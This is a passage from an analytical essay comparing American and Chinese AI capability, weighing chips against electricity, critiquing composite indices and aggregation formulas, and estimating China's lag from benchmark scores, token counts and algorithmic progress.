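The conclusion holds under much less favorable assumptions. Even if Horinger has only 36,000 H100e, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and China's new power plants average only a fifth of their nameplate output, a million H100e would take less than 6 percent of the energy from one year's additions. The investment bank Macquarie reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In an estimate that Ma cites, China's AI industry will need only 1 to 5 percent as much power by 2030 as the country added in the previous five years, compared with 50 to 70 percent for the United States.

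More generating capacity would therefore add almost nothing to China's AI capability, because China is short of chips and can already power the ones it has. Huawei's entire expected chip output for 2026 would need less than 2 GW at Horinger's rate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who worry about China catching up, agree that it has enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make.

Only about 76 percent of the racks in the development zone around Horinger are occupied. The chip shortage may explain the empty racks, but so could weak demand or slow installation, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

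Extra power could still be useful to China in other ways. It lowers the cost of running the chips China has, which matters because they use more electricity per calculation than Nvidia's. A new power line could also relieve a local shortage even though the country as a whole has plenty of electricity.

The largest American site shows the weakness of a national electricity total. The United States has less than half of China's electricity but has built the largest AI data center in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye calculated that Horinger, one of China's largest data centers, had about 7 percent of Colossus 2's compute. Colossus 2 had grown to 1.475 million H100e by late November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which lowers the figure to about 5.5 percent.

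People who favor counting electricity could accept all of this and reply that they are talking about the 2030s. If China solves its chip problem, its spare power will suddenly become very valuable. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on how soon China can make more chips, which a count of power plants doesn't show.

### Does power limit AI in the United States?

Additional power is worth much more in the United States, though how much more is disputed. The best evidence that power has limited American AI comes from accounts of chips without enough electricity to run them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in late 2025 that the company's chips would sit idle without powered buildings to put them in. CSIS also reports that the largest cloud companies couldn't get enough electricity for the chips they already had. When chips are waiting for power, a new power connection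 raises output as soon as it goes live.

Mills reports that 2,600 GW of American power plants and storage projects are waiting to connect to the grid, more than twice its existing capacity, and that the median project takes about five years from application to operation. This queue is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't include data centers and many of the projects will never be built.

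Data centers have their own queue, which is full of speculative requests. Li cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that American grid operators will serve only about 28 percent of the more than 1,000 GW that data centers have requested. Even that share would be at least 280 GW, far more than the 50 GW that Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, cites as a projection for all American AI data centers in 2030. (SemiAnalysis expects much faster growth, with 84 GW of new data centers of all kinds in 2030 alone.) Developers often file several requests for a single project to see which utility can serve them first. Industry insiders cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that about two-thirds of the requests are withdrawn when utilities ask for money.

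Construction delays are similarly disputed. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, July 2026) reported that as much as half of that year's planned capacity could be late. SemiAnalysis had already rejected a version of this claim in June, according to *美国数据中心建设放缓恐慌被指误判* (2026), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu. That version relied on a count by the research firm Sightline Climate, which found only 5 GW under construction out of 12 GW planned. SemiAnalysis checked satellite images and found more than 5 GW at sites belonging to just two cloud companies. Over six months it had changed its forecast for the largest companies' own North American data centers by only 1 percent.

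SemiAnalysis did not deny that some projects were late. One in New Mexico had slipped from 2026 to 2029 because of permit and compliance problems. By November, SemiAnalysis had cut a forecast of spending on AI chips, partly because of delays to 5.8 GW of American capacity, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion*. Slower revenue growth at AI companies and tighter financing also contributed. The revision is worth taking seriously because SemiAnalysis sells data on this industry and had risked its reputation on the June rebuttal.

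### Paying for a way around the grid

Some researchers accept that the grid is slow to deliver new power but doubt that this will hold AI back much, because developers can pay for alternatives. Epoch AI made this argument in a December 2025 newsletter titled "Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?"

The Carnegie figures show why developers would be willing to pay. A 100 MW data center with Nvidia's Blackwell chips would spend around $70 million a year on electricity at American prices and take in nearly $200 million a month, so less than two weeks of revenue would cover the year's bill. The revenue figure assumes high rental prices and steady demand, but even at half that income, the developer could afford several times the normal price for power.

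Many developers are already turning to on-site power to avoid waiting for the grid. When xAI faced a long wait for grid power in Memphis, it rented mobile gas generators that cost far more to run than a large power plant. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that on-site power can bring a data center into operation a year or more sooner. Developers expect to use it at about 30 percent of planned American data centers. They could also agree to use less grid power at the busiest times. The IEA estimates that if data centers cut their demand 1 percent of the time, the American and European grids could support about 110 GW more data center capacity.

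Researchers agree less about how much data centers can rely on on-site power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider it a temporary solution for most projects. Large turbines take two to three years or more to arrive, one leading manufacturer has sold all its turbines through 2028, and on-site gas becomes harder to manage when a data center needs several gigawatts. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues are more optimistic, having found that newer suppliers of engines and fuel cells had made the turbine shortage easier to overcome than many feared. They expect on-site power to supply well over half of new American data centers from 2028, and report that leading developers are planning sites of more than 5 GW in Texas with their own generation.

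Money is less effective against local opposition. By the time of Goldman Sachs's October report, developers had canceled or significantly delayed 86 projects in 2026, and 76 of those had direct links to opposition from residents. Goldman presents these projects as evidence of a power bottleneck, but a generator does not help a developer who can't get permission to build. A private gas plant may even make neighbors angrier. In a Gallup poll from March 2026, 71 percent of American adults opposed AI data centers in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. In a Pew survey that summer, 54 percent called data centers mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 percent in January.

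So far, opposition and slow grids have had more effect on where American companies build and what they pay than on whether they build. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, October 2026) identified 40 campuses in advanced construction, with more than 24 GW due to open in 2027, and warned that the shortage could shift from power to chips. Earlier that year, CNAS had concluded that this shift had already happened. Either way, a powered site in the United States is still worth a great deal to a company with chips ready to install.

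## The case for combining many inputs

The United States ranks first by chips and China by electricity, so many analysts count both, along with talent, money, research and data. BCG Henderson Institute (2026), part of the consulting firm BCG, compared the two countries on six inputs: capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute. It concluded that the United States had kept its lead through its talent and its use of capital, which a count of chips or power plants would miss. JPMorganChase points to Chinese strengths that a comparison of compute and models would also miss, such as a deep pool of AI engineers and control over key parts of the hardware supply chain.

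Scoring inputs separately also makes it easier to see what people disagree about. The newsletter Interconnect describes a Wall Street Journal feature in which six experts scored the contest without seeing each other's scores, and all six put the United States ahead. The newsletter's author had scored five layers separately (energy, infrastructure, chips, foundation models and applications), so a reader who doubts the result can identify which layer's score they think is wrong.

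One bad figure also distorts an index of many inputs less. TRG Datacenters' ranking put the United Arab Emirates second in the world by counting data centers that did not exist. In an index of 40 equally weighted indicators, each scored from 0 to 100, an error in one indicator can move a country's overall score by at most 2.5 points.

### How Stanford and Tortoise build their indices

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is one of the best documented of these indices. The 2024 edition compared 36 countries on 42 indicators, which the researchers grouped into eight "pillars", including research, the economy, education, public opinion and infrastructure (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, 2024). They favored indicators with data for many countries over several years, which ruled out some important ones. For example, they considered including the share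 of businesses that use AI, but the surveys covered too few countries.

The infrastructure pillar had four indicators: exports of semiconductor parts, the number of supercomputers, their speed, and internet speed. The supercomputer data came from the Top500, a list of machines whose owners choose to submit results, so the data left out most commercial AI data centers. None of the 42 indicators measured electricity. An index with dozens of indicators can still miss the two inputs that matter most in the dispute over chips and power.

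To put exports, patents and internet speeds on one scale, the researchers used a method called min-max scaling:

Score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The leading country scores 100 and the last scores 0. Suppose the United States has seven times China's compute and the lowest country has none. The United States scores 100 and China about 14. If the United States doubles its compute while China's stays the same, the American score is still 100 and China's falls to about 7. The scores are relative to the leader's position, so a country's score can fall even if the country has lost nothing.

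Four senior members of the team then each gave every pillar and indicator a weight from 0 to 10, and the team used the median. A pillar's score is the weighted average of its indicators, and a country's total is the weighted average of its pillars. The weights partly reflect data quality. The team thought education and responsible AI were relatively important but gave them lower weights because the data covered some countries much better than others. Users can change any weight with a slider on the website.

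Where a country has no data for an indicator, the researchers give it the median of all the countries. Five of the indicators come from LinkedIn, which closed its last Chinese jobs app in 2023, so some of China's scores may be medians rather than measurements of China.

The British news company Tortoise Media publishes the broader Global AI Index. According to SecurityInformed, the 2024 edition covers 83 countries and has three pillars: implementation, innovation and investment. Fattorini and colleagues count 122 indicators in the index, some of which, such as total public spending on research and development, are not specific to AI. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) classifies Stanford's tool as measuring the supply of AI and Tortoise's as measuring both supply and demand.

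Tortoise also combines "scale", a country's total AI capacity, with "intensity", its capacity relative to its population and economy. Stanford instead lets users switch between total and per-person figures. Keeping the two measures separate is better for comparing national capability, because a small country such as Singapore can have a lot of AI activity per person and still lack the compute to train a leading model.

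### Why the scorecards disagree

China has its own index, which a government research institute produces with Peking University. It scores 46 countries on 41 indicators, according to *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026), a news report in China's Science and Technology Daily. Like Stanford's index, it puts the United States first and China second, but with a much smaller gap between them.

| Index | Year of data | United States | China | Gap |
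|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2024 edition | 2023 | 70.06 | 40.17 | 29.89 |
| Stanford, 2025 edition | 2024 | 78.60 | 36.95 | 41.65 |
| Chinese institute, 2026 edition | 2025 | 78.44 | 60.49 | 17.95 |

The indices use different scales, so comparing the size of their gaps means little, but the gaps also moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2024, the gap in the Chinese index narrowed from 22.02 points to 19.96, while the gap between Stanford's published scores grew by almost 12 points.

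Part of that growth may come from a change of method. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes a "streamlined indicator set", and AI Spectrum India reports that the number of scored indicators fell from 42 to 23. The United Kingdom dropped from third place in the 2024 edition to fifth in the next, while India placed third with 21.59 points, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. The published totals alone don't show how much of this movement came from changes in the countries and how much from changes in the index. Stanford HAI plans another update by the end of 2026, according to its *AI Index Report 2026*.

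The details of the Chinese index are more informative than its total. China gained more than 10 points on the United States on several indicators, including data centers, patents per person and activity in open-source projects. One of the institute's directors acknowledged that China still had less AI compute and that the gap in venture capital had widened. The overall gap narrowed partly because of patents, which can't substitute for the compute needed to run models.

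Some differences come from what counts as a country. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026) originally ranked the European Union alongside Germany, France and other members, and so counted the same data centers and companies twice. The revised version ranks 24 economies and shows the EU separately.

When totals are close, the choice of factors and weights can decide which country ranks first. In December 2026 the investment bank Morgan Stanley published a scorecard with nine factors, on which the scores reportedly add up to 73 for China and 72 for the United States. It is unclear whether the bank itself added them. Removing any factor on which China led by at least two points would put the United States first, as would doubling the weight of any factor on which the United States led by at least two.

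### How a strength can hide a shortage

Adding scores also assumes that strength in one input makes up for weakness in another, which researchers who build indices call compensability. In Stanford's infrastructure pillar, a country with few supercomputers can raise its score with fast internet connections. Changing the weights changes how much internet speed is needed to offset a lack of computing power, but enough speed will still offset it unless the user sets the weight for internet speed to zero.

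A scorecard from E*TRADE, Morgan Stanley's brokerage, gives each country a single score for "scaling capacity", which covers computing power, data centers and energy. China gets 4 and the United States 3.5. According to the accompanying text, China has more energy production and transmission, while the United States has better access to advanced chips and over 60 percent of the world's data center capacity. China's electricity outweighs its lack of chips in the score, even though chips are what limit its AI output. The score makes more sense as a forecast of how far each country could expand if China solved its chip problem.

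Averaging indicators can hide large differences between countries. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), the standard guide to building indices, from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives an example with four indicators. One country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and another scores 6 on all four, so both average 6. The handbook also explains that the weights in an average are rates of exchange between indicators, although people usually choose them to express importance. If research has twice the weight of infrastructure, a 5-point gain in research cancels a 10-point loss in infrastructure, even if research cannot replace any of the missing infrastructure.

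A geometric mean reduces the problem. It multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so one very low score pulls down the whole result. In the handbook's example, the uneven country gets 2.1 and the balanced one still gets 6. The United Nations switched to a geometric mean in 2010 for its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. The ordinary average it used before let a high income fully offset poor health.

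The economist Martin Ravallion objected that the new formula valued a longer life much less in poor countries than in rich ones. Because the formula multiplied the scores, a poor country's low income score mattered so much that a little economic growth could outweigh a fall in life expectancy. The formula no longer treated health and income as perfect substitutes, but it still set a rate of exchange between them, though one that was harder to see.

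Stanford couldn't multiply its existing scores either, because min-max scaling gives the lowest-scoring country on each indicator a zero, and multiplying by zero would make its whole total zero. The Human Development Index avoids this by fixing its minimum values in advance, such as a life expectancy of 20 years, well below what countries record.

### When the scarcest input sets the limit

People who think in terms of binding constraints go further than the geometric mean. In their view, a surplus of one input does nothing to relieve a shortage of another. For chips and electricity, the rule is:

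Y = min(chips/a, power/b)

Y is output, and each unit of it requires *a* chips and an amount *b* of power. Y equals the output that the chips could support or the output that the power could support, whichever is smaller. Economists call this a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief.

Suppose one unit of output requires one unit of chips and one of power. Country A has 10 units of chips and 3 of power, and Country B has 2 units of chips and 12 of power. A can produce 3 units of output, leaving 7 units of chips unused, and B can produce 2, leaving 10 units of power unused. Each country's output is the minimum of its two inputs. The next table compares this minimum with the sum and the product of the inputs, and shows how much each result would rise with one more unit of chips or power.

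| Rule | Country A | Country B | A: one more chip unit | A: one more power unit | B: one more chip unit | B: one more power unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 13 | 14 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Product | 30 | 24 | +3 | +10 | +12 | +2 |
| Minimum | 3 | 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

B ranks first under the sum, but A ranks first under the product and the minimum. Under the sum, both countries could spend on either input. Under the minimum, A should spend only on power until it has added 7 units, and B should spend only on chips until it has added 10. The priorities are the same under the product, but adding to the input a country has in surplus still raises its score somewhat.

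Another weakness of sums is that the ranking can depend on the units. If the power unit were twice as large, A would have 1.5 units of power and B would have 6. The sums would then be 11.5 for A and 8 for B, so A would be first even though neither country had changed. Both products would halve, so A would stay ahead by the same ratio. The minimum wouldn't change, because *b* would halve along with the amount of power.

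Adding up inputs gives the right ranking when countries can freely exchange what they have too much of for what they lack. If the two countries could trade chips for power one for one with the rest of the world, A could swap 3.5 units of chips for 3.5 of power and produce 6.5 units of output. B could swap 5 units of power for 5 of chips and produce 7, which is more than A, as the sum implies. In AI, such exchanges are often impossible. American export controls limit how many chips China can buy at any price, and nobody can ship electricity from Inner Mongolia to Virginia.

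The minimum rule has weaknesses too. Its result depends entirely on the estimate for the scarcest input, which may be the least certain one. Epoch AI's high estimate for the compute smuggled into China, for example, is more than five times its low one. When chips are the limit, all of that uncertainty carries into the result, whereas an average of many inputs would dilute it. The rule also gives no value to a surplus that may become useful later, such as China's spare electricity in the 2030s. And it requires good figures for *a* and *b*, which change whenever manufacturers make chips more efficient.

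A low score on an index is a poor way to identify the scarcest input. WITSA (2026), an international association of technology industry groups, scores countries on seven pillars and finds the lowest average in entrepreneurship, at 30.6, compared with 62.8 for data. It concludes that entrepreneurship is the capability that most determines an economy's standing and the one the world is least able to supply. But the average depends on how the index scales each pillar. Under min-max scaling, one country with a very large lead pushes the other countries' scores toward zero, even if they have all they need. Finding a binding constraint requires estimating each input's marginal value, which an average score doesn't provide.

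### Between the sum and the minimum

Most real inputs can replace one another to some extent. A country with plenty of electricity can run less efficient chips, for instance, but it still needs chips. Economists often describe such cases with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced in 1961:

Y = [s × C^r + (1 − s) × P^r]^(1/r)

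C is chips and P is power, each divided by the amount that one unit of output requires. The share *s*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on chips. The substitution parameter *r* sets how easily one input can replace the other and can take any value up to 1.

When *r* is 1, the formula is a weighted sum, and each input can fully replace the other. As *r* approaches 0, the result approaches C^s × P^(1−s), a weighted product that economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. As *r* falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the smaller of C and P.

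Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r) and measures how strongly producers adjust their mix of inputs when relative prices change. If power becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to chips and the elasticity is 2, producers will raise the ratio of power to chips by about 2 percent. If the elasticity is 0, they won't change the ratio, because extra power would be useless without more chips.

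With equal weights (*s* = 0.5), the formula gives these results for the two countries:

| Value of *r* | Elasticity of substitution | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum) | Infinite | 6.50 | 7.00 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.95 |
| Approaching 0 (product) | 1 | 5.48 | 4.90 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 4.62 | 3.43 |
| Approaching minus infinity (minimum) | 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

A leads whenever the elasticity is below roughly 2.1, and B leads only if chips and power replace each other more easily than that. Two analysts could agree on every figure for both countries and still rank them differently because they disagree about the elasticity. Most scorecards fix the elasticity implicitly, with no discussion of the choice, because they use a weighted average, which always sets *r* to 1.

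The CES formula requires an estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which is hard to measure. Researchers would normally estimate it from how companies change their mix of inputs as prices change, but long contracts and export controls keep many AI companies from responding to prices. The elasticity also depends on how long companies have to adjust. A data center operator can do little about a chip shortage this month but may be able to redesign its systems around different chips in a few years.

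A single elasticity can't describe every pair of inputs either. Electricity from a gas turbine can replace electricity from the grid almost perfectly, but neither can replace memory. Economists handle this by nesting one formula inside another. They might first add the two sources of electricity, then combine the total with chips at a much lower elasticity. A nested formula can include as many inputs as a scorecard does, without letting fast internet make up for missing processors. But it needs an elasticity estimate for every level, and a wrong estimate can change the ranking just as a wrong weight can.

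### Gross and net resources

Before combining inputs, an analyst has to decide how much of each one is available. In *The Power of Nations* (*International Security*, 2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argued that common measures of national power, such as GDP and military spending, count a country's gross resources without subtracting what it has to spend to feed, govern and protect its own people. Only the remainder, its net resources, can give it power over other countries. Nineteenth-century China had one of the world's largest economies but lost wars to Britain and Japan, in part because most of its output went to supporting an enormous, poor population.

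Net resources are hard to measure, so Beckley multiplied GDP by GDP per person as a rough substitute. If two countries each have a GDP of 100, and one has 10 people while the other has 50, the first scores 1,000 and the second 200. Beckley compared this measure with the outcomes of wars and disputes over two centuries and found that it identified the winners better than GDP did. It also did better than the Composite Index of National Capability, a widely used index that averages each country's share of six world totals, including population, energy use, and iron and steel production.

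This is useful evidence against adding up gross totals because it comes from testing an index against real events, which publishers of AI scorecards seldom do. It doesn't show which formula would work best for AI, because winning a war is very different from training a model. Beckley's measure also differs from the older index in several ways, so multiplication alone may not explain its success.

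The distinction between gross and net supply still applies to AI inputs. Homes, offices and factories already use most of the electricity American power plants produce, so a new data center can use only what is left at its location, plus whatever it generates itself. Chinese factories also reduce the electricity available for AI, but what remains is still more than the country's AI chips need. Subtracting existing demand therefore matters much more to an estimate of American AI capability than to one of China's.

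## The case for judging by results

Comparing countries by their inputs requires deciding how those inputs combine, and the ranking can depend on an elasticity that nobody has measured well. Judging them by results avoids that step. In the bicycle workshops, this means counting finished bicycles instead of frames and wheels.

Judging by results is most useful when countries face different constraints. The score of China's best AI model reflects everything that went into it, including things outsiders struggle to count, such as smuggled chips, efficient software, the skill of its engineers and any ways they have found to manage with fewer chips. An analyst can also compare a country's results with its resources. A country that trains a model nearly as good as a rival's with a seventh of the compute is getting more out of its chips, which a count of chips would miss.

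Analysts look at three main kinds of result: how capable a country's best model is, how much AI work the country does, and how widely its people and companies use AI.

### How a score becomes a lag in months

Researchers measure a model's capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Most benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, because the leading models soon solve nearly every task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to combine many benchmarks into one scale, even if the models were not all tested on the same ones. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

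The idea comes from exam scoring, where a fair mark depends on how hard the questions were. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a simple version:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is a model's capability, δ is a task's difficulty, and p is the chance that the model solves the task. If θ and δ are equal, the model succeeds half the time. A statistical program finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. The ECI applies a similar method to scores on whole benchmarks. Epoch AI set the ECI's scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

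There are two ways to turn a gap in points into a lag in months, and they can give quite different answers. One is to find the date when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025, and the model scored 145.05 in Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models. OpenAI's o3 had reached that score on April 16, which makes the lag almost seven months.

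The other method divides the gap by the speed at which the best models improve, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 Pro, the top American model in early November, scored 150.34, and its 5.3-point lead over Kimi comes to about four and a half months. Twelve days later Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.99, and the same calculation gave nearly eight months. The uncertainty in Kimi's score, from 142.8 to 147.0, equals about three and a half months of improvement. A change of a month or two in the reported lag therefore means little.

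### The lag through 2025 and 2026

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months on the ECI, with a range of four to 14. CAISI got a similar result in April 2026, when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only two months.

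The choice of benchmarks explains most of that disagreement. The next table compares DeepSeek V4 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks CAISI used.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
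| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench (non-public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 32% | 39 |

DeepSeek V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 on well-known public benchmarks but did much worse on two benchmarks that developers could not easily have prepared for. CAISI, which ran the evaluation, is part of the US government and so has an interest in the outcome, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. In CAISI's overall ranking, GPT-5.5 had about 13 times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

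The table also shows why percentage gaps are hard to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews, reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-run newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of about 3 percent. The same two models can be 3 points apart in mathematics and 39 in cybersecurity, so an average depends heavily on how many easy tests it includes. The average gap also shrinks automatically as both countries' models approach 100 percent on those easy tests.

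Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, led some observers to conclude that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reported that it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was far behind the leading American models in cybersecurity. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the leading models averaged 28.5. In 41 tests of exploiting software flaws, it never took full control of a target, while the leading models did so in about 20.

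| Period | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models on the ECI | 7 months on average |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and American models in five fields | About 8 months |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models on the ECI | 4 months on average |
| November 2026 | Freedom Frequency | Leading American and Chinese laboratories | 6 to 9 months |

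The third row covers open-weight models, which anyone can download, rather than the models of a single country. Many of the best are Chinese, but the category also includes American and European models. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, the British government's AI Security Institute also reported that the gap for open models in cybersecurity narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026.

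Epoch AI's open-weight figures also show that the lag in months depends on how fast the leaders are improving. In October 2025, open models were three months and about seven points behind. In the first months of 2026, the gap was four months and eight points. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year, eight points would take almost seven months, so the leaders must have been improving faster than that. The broad tests give little sign that China has steadily closed the gap. The estimated lag of six to nine months in November 2026 is close to the average since 2023, but the estimate comes from an essay that gives no method for it.

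### Counting tokens

The capability of one model is a poor guide to how much work a country's AI systems do. That work is often measured by the number of tokens they process. China's National Data Administration reported that daily use in China had passed 30 trillion tokens by the end of June 2025, about 300 times the level at the start of 2024. The US government published no equivalent figure, but Google alone reported processing more than 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day.

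Those totals are too old to describe the situation in late 2026, and they would be a poor comparison even if they were new. Google's total covers users around the world, and neither total shows which models processed the tokens. The computation per token varies greatly between models, because a language model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses. Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them for any one token, so a token takes about 44 billion operations. A model that used 220 billion parameters would need ten times as many. A country could therefore process ten times as many tokens with the same amount of computation by switching to smaller models.

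Adjusting for price doesn't solve the problem, because developers charge different prices for different kinds of token. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in cost and ability:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New text that the model reads | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Text it has already read and stored | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
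| Text it writes | $3.48 | $4.50 |

DeepSeek V4 cost more than twice as much for new text but a fifth as much for stored text. The cost of finishing a task also depends on how many tokens each model needs. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

More tokens can even indicate inefficiency. The analyst Brendan Burke called American laboratories "token hogs" because they design their systems to explore widely (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, Fortune). If a Chinese model solves the same problem with half the tokens, it will appear to have done half the work when judged by token count.

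Completed tasks would be a better unit. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin tracks how businesses use AI, told Fortune that Chinese models handled about 75 percent of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. The American models still did better on the most complex tasks. If those tasks are worth much more than the rest, the country with the best models could produce more value while completing fewer tasks. A count of tasks would therefore need to account for their value.

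### Use across the economy

Some analysts think people who compare countries by their best models misunderstand what China is trying to do. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress", partly because they lack compute and partly because of government policy. Judged by the goals in Kyle Chan's Brookings testimony (efficiency, adoption and physical uses), a model that is eight months old but cheap enough for every factory could be worth more to a country than a slightly better one that few companies can afford.

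Chan gives evidence of progress on all three. Chinese laboratories have sharply reduced the computation and memory their models need. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads. The Chinese company Unitree announced that it had made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. But Chan reports that American companies earn far more from their models, and that Waymo and Tesla are widely regarded as the leaders in self-driving cars.

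Downloads are a weak measure of use. A company can download a model and never run it, or download it once and serve millions of people. Download counts also show little about which country benefits. The American company Airbnb relies heavily on a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen, for customer service. That is a success for Alibaba, but it doesn't show that China's own economy is using AI more.

These other races still require plenty of chips, and Chan attributes the focus on efficiency largely to necessity.

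### Why a large compute gap produces a small lag

The United States has about seven times China's compute, yet China's lag is less than a year, largely because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December by Anthropic's chief science officer, presents data on how the company's models had improved. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI's Grok 4, a much weaker model from July 2025, took 5 × 10^26.

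Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability to progress in algorithms. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. That fits Anthropic's argument that laboratories need compute to find better algorithms. But once a method is known, a competitor can often use it without repeating the search.

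A simple formula gives a sense of how much this helps a country that is behind:

Lag in months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

R is how many times more compute the leader has, and g is how many times less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. If g is 6, a developer with a sixth of the leader's compute can match today's best model in a year. The formula assumes that both countries spend the same share of their compute on training their best model and that the follower learns new methods immediately. For a sevenfold gap in compute, it gives:

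| Annual reduction in compute needed (g) | Basis | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Estimate for 2012–2023, first stage of training only | 21 months |
| 6 times | Epoch AI's estimate | 13 months |
| 16 times | Low estimate of catch-up progress | 8 months |
| 60 times | High estimate of catch-up progress | 6 months |

The sixfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The last two rows use the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looked at how quickly models using less compute matched the capabilities of earlier ones. Those rows best fit the observed lag of six to nine months, but this may be partly a coincidence. A commenter on the paper objected that a few wasteful models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the estimate. A model that uses far more compute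 than it needs is easy to match with less. The catch-up rate would also include any help followers got from distillation, so it can't show how much they achieved with better methods alone.

Individual models fit the general pattern. Kimi K2 Thinking took about a fifth as much compute to train as the original GPT-4 and scored 19 points higher on the ECI. It probably took less than a hundredth as much compute as Grok 4, which scored only about two points higher.

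Much of the knowledge behind these gains is public. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with published methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, which any laboratory could have used. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The experiments were tiny by commercial standards and covered only the first stage of training, so the exact factors may not apply to leading models.

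Chinese laboratories also share methods with one another. DeepSeek reduced the computation needed for attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate each piece of text to the others, and its competitor Z.ai adopted the method. Burke estimates that such methods reduced the complexity of the attention calculation by a factor of ten. American companies can also read the papers describing these methods, but they publish less of their own research than they once did.

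Algorithms can't replace compute indefinitely. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements only help in large training runs. A country whose laboratories can't carry out such runs would gain little from those methods, even if they were public.

### How much does distillation explain?

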